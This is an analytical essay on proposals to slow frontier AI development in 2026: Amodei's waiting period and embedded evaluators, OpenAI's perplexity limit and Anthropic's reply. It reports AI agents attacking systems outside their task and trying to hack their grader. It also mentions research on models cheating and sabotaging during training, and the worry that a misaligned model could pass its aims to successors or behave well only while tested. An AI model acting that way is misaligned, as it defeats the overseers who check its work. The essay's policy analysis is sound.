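Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought that this loop, left unchecked, could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

Later measurements support him on the speed. In November the evaluator METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also reports "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so in OpenAI's published record of how well its models predict text. But that record reflects every cause of progress, including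 more chips and better human ideas. METR's figure measures AI's help more directly, but a single figure can't show a runaway loop, in which the speed-up would keep growing from one generation to the next.

The other reason was the July incident at OpenAI, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their assigned task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

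The danger in that warning would arrive between March and September 2027. The warning assumes that hacking ability will keep growing quickly, which the British AI Security Institute's tests make easy to believe, and that developers won't fix the misbehaviour in the meantime, which is much harder to predict. Amodei added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

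### What to do with the time

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. Amodei still thinks this made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

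Anthropic's own research supports part of this, because its researchers could run their study of cheating and sabotage only on a model capable of attempting them.

But the time could have been used for more than alignment research. California's SB 53 came two and a half years after the letter, and a pause in 2023 might have let governments start regulating when they were less far behind the technology. Amodei seems to have seen some value in a slowdown then, since he accepted the prospect of one in his Senate testimony that July. He now lists more time for public debate among the benefits of pacing.

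His reasoning could also justify waiting again, because next year's models will always be better subjects than this year's. *How to pace the US frontier*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, examines this problem in more detail. It agrees that time is worth more late in the process, when haste is more dangerous and capable models can help with safety research. It also warns that a government that plans to slow AI later may change its mind, or may pass the dangerous point before people agree that they have reached it. The group is confident that aggressive slowing makes sense once AI has fully automated programming, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to slow aggressively now, but all favour a moderate trial. That seems about right, and it is roughly Amodei's current position.

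### Evaluators, allies and China

Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not insist on taking them in that order.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with lasting, employee-like access to a developer. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic's June proposal had relied on evaluators who would review a risk report every six months. An evaluator working alongside the staff is much more likely to notice a risky internal model or a filter that someone recently switched off.

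Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators station supervisors inside the largest banks, but the record there is mixed. After the 2008 crash, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its supervision, which found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who see Anthropic's employees every day could become too deferential too, and Sacks already considers METR too close to the company. Rotating the evaluators regularly, which Americans for Responsible Innovation included in its August blueprint, would help.

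Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for competitors. It agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, and Amodei wrote at the end of November that embedded evaluators had begun work. According to AI Futures Project, the employee-level access that METR has had at Anthropic falls short of being fully embedded. Apollo Research has announced a pilot "towards embedded evaluations" with OpenAI. Apollo's paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has co-authors at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such joint papers are useful for science but slightly complicate an evaluator's independence. According to Amodei, the White House also recommended similar steps for the whole industry in an Accord on Super Intelligence.

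Coordination among democracies means their frontier developers would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel under antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some of the most useful agreements would need government support.

He wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its chip export controls, and to take seriously how difficult the agreement would be to verify. He has welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

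Asking China to slow AI development while trying to keep it behind has a partial precedent in the Cold War, when the United States denied advanced technology to the Soviet Union but still signed the first SALT agreements on nuclear weapons with it in 1972. Those agreements froze missile forces that were roughly equal, whereas a mutual slowdown in AI would keep China in second place. China might still accept, because losing control of AI would hurt it too. It would have more reason to accept if the United States offered chips in return, but Amodei's plan rules that out.

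Chip export controls make it easier for democracies to slow down by themselves. AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. The lead would therefore allow roughly a year of slowing, the low end of what Amodei hopes for. Better security might extend that, since China may steal the models of a developer that races ahead with poor security. The controls and a slowdown are compatible for that year, but a longer slowdown would need China's consent, which the controls make harder to get.

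### Five principles for Congress

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible federal law with five elements:

1. Risk assessment. Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally.
2. Testing and auditing. The most advanced models would have to go through both.
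3. Embedded evaluators. The law would require the employee-like access that Anthropic has granted voluntarily.
4. A speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.
5. Pacing tied to safety. Regulation would allow for delaying a release, or preventing it, when a model might pose a major risk.

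The duty to assess risks before training partly addresses critics' complaint that Anthropic's June proposal regulated only the deployment of AI, but an assessment alone doesn't stop anything. The speed limit is the only new element that would restrict how developers use a model internally even if it had passed every test.

Amodei also changed his position on state regulation. He wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's leaked draft had taken the opposite position six weeks earlier. He also wanted existing liability law to remain in force, so that a developer could not escape a lawsuit just by showing that it had obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the draft, agreed strongly with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The phrase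 "in most areas" leaves room for dispute over which areas are exceptions.

### Fourteen days or sixty

The waiting period is the most original part of the plan. Amodei says AI has helped to improve AI for years in routine ways, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build the next one, without anyone intervening or understanding what was happening. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it. He wants the wait to work like the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which keep the chain reaction from running away.

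Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He thinks the race is likely to end in human extinction. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, giving everyone less than three months of extra life.

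Even that overstates the delay, as Häggström half acknowledges, because the developer continues its research with the previous model during the wait. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In a 60-day wait, the developer does work with the old model that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so it loses only 20 days. The table applies both ways of counting to six generations, assuming that each takes longer to build than the wait lasts. It also gives the maximum number of times a year that a model could help build a better one, which then helps build another.

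| Length of wait | Delay if research stopped | Delay if the old model carries on | Most rounds of self-improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 360 days | 120 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 540 days | 180 days | 4 |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay using a much more detailed model of AI progress, built by AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, close to the results of the simple calculation. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he says he wants. On these numbers they're right, unless the agency used its power to lengthen the wait.

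The last column gives the best argument for a waiting period, which has the most effect when AI development is fastest. A wait hardly matters while each generation takes many months to build. But if AI learned to build a successor in a few days, a 90-day wait would still limit the loop to four rounds a year, and people might be able to follow what was happening in each. The wait would have to be long enough, because a 14-day one would allow as many as 26 rounds a year, which nobody could supervise properly.

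Even a two-week wait has some value for testing. A misaligned model that helps train its successor could pass on its aims, and the wait gives evaluators a chance to catch it first. But they would have to work quickly, and a model that recognises their tests might behave well until the wait ends.

A law would also need to define a "significantly" more capable model, or a developer might improve its models in many small steps and never have to wait. Somebody would also have to decide which work counts as improving capabilities, which is difficult because the same experiment often helps with both safety and performance. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make such judgements. One of its proposals is much stricter than Amodei's and would let developers use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. That would limit the loop of AI improving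 AI to about four rounds in three years.

### What Anthropic has done by itself

The 14-day trial is the smallest of Anthropic's voluntary steps. The company has also delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, which he called "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

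Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Constantin adds that the pause will last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve, and that some launches have been delayed. The company also held back full internal use of one frontier model. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

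Anthropic has also moved staff away from making models more capable. Dozens of technical employees had already left those teams, and more than 100 others were following. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes them as people from pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. They include several of the most senior leaders of that work. This may be the most convincing of the voluntary steps, because skilled researchers are scarce and competitors can see that they have stopped working on more capable models.

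These are real costs for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier, but investors didn't seem alarmed, and the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. It's harder to say how much the steps slow AI as a whole. Constantin notes that the day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors must do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever others do, and he wants Anthropic to stop and tell people why. Amodei rejects a halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

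Those reasons against stopping alone are weaker against a 60-day wait. If each model speeds up research by half, a 60-day wait sets research back about 20 days per generation, less than half the delay that Anthropic has already accepted for its next model. The setbacks would add up over several generations if nobody else followed, but Anthropic could absorb at least one to try the period it recommends to Congress. Legislators would learn more from that trial than from a 14-day one.

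### OpenAI's limit and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI has proposed a different way to slow development. On 22 November its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should agree on limits based partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Lower scores mean better predictions. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI's behaviour.

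Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. That is roughly the difference between choosing among nearly three equally likely continuations and choosing between two.

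This limit is very attractive because it uses a number. A promise not to train a model below a given loss is fairly clear, unlike a promise to build AI carefully, which is hard to check. By publishing the figures, OpenAI also showed competitors where it stood. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing "more than Anthropic did".

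Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It published its own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the scores. Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3, which also has about the same loss, scores 149. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

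Kaplan therefore worries most that developers who are barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic's cheating study gives some support to this worry, because its model went wrong during reinforcement learning.

Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily build a shared set of text on which to measure every company, which would solve the problem of comparing them. They take the objection about reinforcement learning more seriously, because existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. These models could then find ways to improve AI despite the limit.

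Larsen and colleagues also describe two problems with the limit. First, a developer could cheat, for example by training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would be almost as useful, but its perplexity would be infinite on text containing that letter, because it would give such text zero probability. Second, companies could save up better training methods while the limit is in force, and progress could jump if the agreement ended or somebody stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as it stands, as long as a reasonable outsider judges compliance. They would favour it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

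Amodei's waiting period avoids the problem with reinforcement learning, because it would apply to a much more capable model however the developer had trained it. It wouldn't stop anyone from building or selling that model, whereas OpenAI's limit would keep developers from building it, at least by the most obvious route. The two would work better together than alone, but both would let unused progress build up.

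Anthropic has the better answer on enforcement. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposals name no outside verifier, while Kaplan wants outside evaluators working inside the companies. Without them, each company would be checking its own work on private code.

AI Futures Project would rather limit how developers use their computing power. It suggests requiring them to spend at least 70% of it on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would find this easier to check than a judgement about risk. It would also slow progress far more than a 60-day wait, and developers would like it much less.

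### The new Congress

National Review's Terry presented Amodei's latest proposals as another request for the government to impose his preferred rules on every frontier developer. The cool reception she described fits conservative commentators better than the industry, where rivals disagree about how to slow down but no longer argue against it. OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day saying that they had paused the training and evaluation of their top models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

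Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027. The chip controls may become law before then as part of the defence package. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it, probably with the federal minimum that Trahan described in November, and senators are likely to return to their own plan for a legal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Both would come close to Amodei's principles on testing and on blocking dangerous releases.

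He expects the coming months to be intense for AI legislation and says he will be personally involved, in the states and in Washington. In the post that 凤凰网 translated, he promises that Anthropic will support all five elements and will back bills or propose amendments depending on how well each bill fits them. He also says the company may revise its proposals as it learns from its voluntary measures.

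The waiting period will be the hardest of his proposals to pass. It is the least familiar, and a president who has complained about burdens on the industry would have to sign it. Anthropic will not begin pretraining its next generation of models until January at the earliest, so Congress may have to decide on a legally required wait before the company has tried even its own short one on more than a few models.
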